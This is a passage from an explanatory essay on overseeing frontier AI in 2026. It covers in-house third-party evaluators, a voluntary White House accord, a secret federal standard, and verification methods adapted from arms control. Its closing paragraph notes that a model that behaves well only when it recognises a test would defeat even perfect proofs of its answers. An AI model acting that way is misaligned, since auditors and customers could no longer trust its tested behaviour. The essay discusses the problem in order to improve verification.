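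In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff could see failed tests and abandoned drafts that never reach a system card, but they could also come to depend on the company for their access and their next contract. The Drell panel's rules for Red Teams would help limit that dependence. The evaluators should have had no part in building the model, and they should be able to take disputes to someone the company does not control.

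On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Financial auditing works partly because the law requires companies to open their books and accountants have agreed rules for judging them. An AI auditor has no comparable rules, and could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without finding out whether its model was safe.

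### A standard that nobody can read

Unlike the nuclear departments, the US government has kept even its standard for AI developers secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

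Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out its use to create compulsory licences for AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

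The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, concludes that this amounts to licensing. It fears that a president could favour a company he had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model. These dangers are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It has stronger evidence for its main point, because OpenAI itself announced that it had limited a release at the government's request.

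Secrecy is harder to defend for AI than for a warhead's safety analysis. The government may have good reason to hide test questions about hacking or biological weapons, but publishing a limit such as "one in a million per accident" would not help an attacker. If the government doesn't publish its standard, outsiders can't tell whether it held two companies to the same standard. The Center wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as they disclose the decision and courts can review it.

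### Proving a claim without revealing the model

Arms inspectors have long had to check things their owners want to hide. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model gives off no such signal. Its weights and code do not outwardly show whether it would disobey an order.

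*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to compare warheads without seeing inside them. The inspector has one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine and wants to know whether a second is the same. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If 3,000 neutrons would reach one detector, for example, the owner loads it with 7,000 to make 10,000. A genuine warhead then produces a uniform reading, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake produces an uneven one.

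The owner could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspector chooses at random which set goes with which warhead. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping it in all ten rounds.

Researchers have proposed similar methods for AI.

| Method | What an outsider could confirm | What it leaves open |
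|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | Two files contain the same model | How the model behaves |
| Test inside a protected chip | This model got this score on this test | Whether the chip is secure and the test is a good one |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model gave this answer to this question | How it would answer other questions |
| Monitoring of computing power | Roughly how much computing a developer used | What the developer used it for |

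A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole weights file. Changing a single parameter changes the number, but nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. The second method uses the same protected chips that are used for encrypted weights. The auditor adds encrypted test questions, and only a signed score comes out. Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both have to trust the company that made the chip.

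A zero-knowledge proof replaces that trust with a mathematical check. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which identifies them like a fingerprint, then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. The proof is quick to check and reveals nothing else about the weights, but it is slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported producing each proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the 3,000 failure-free answers needed to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take one machine about a month, and a trillion-parameter model is about 77 times larger.

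Monitoring computing power is less ambitious. Help Net Security suggests it as a starting point for military AI because large computers leave a measurable footprint. Governments would still have to agree to it, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026.

None of these methods can prove that a model is safe. The neutron test has the same limit, since it shows only that two warheads match and would pass a pair with the same dangerous fault. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even a perfect proof of its test answers would record only the good behaviour. The methods could settle the narrower question of whether the model answering a customer is the version that AISI or anyone else tested. This matters in practice because companies replace their models every few months, and customers currently have to take the company's word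 for it.
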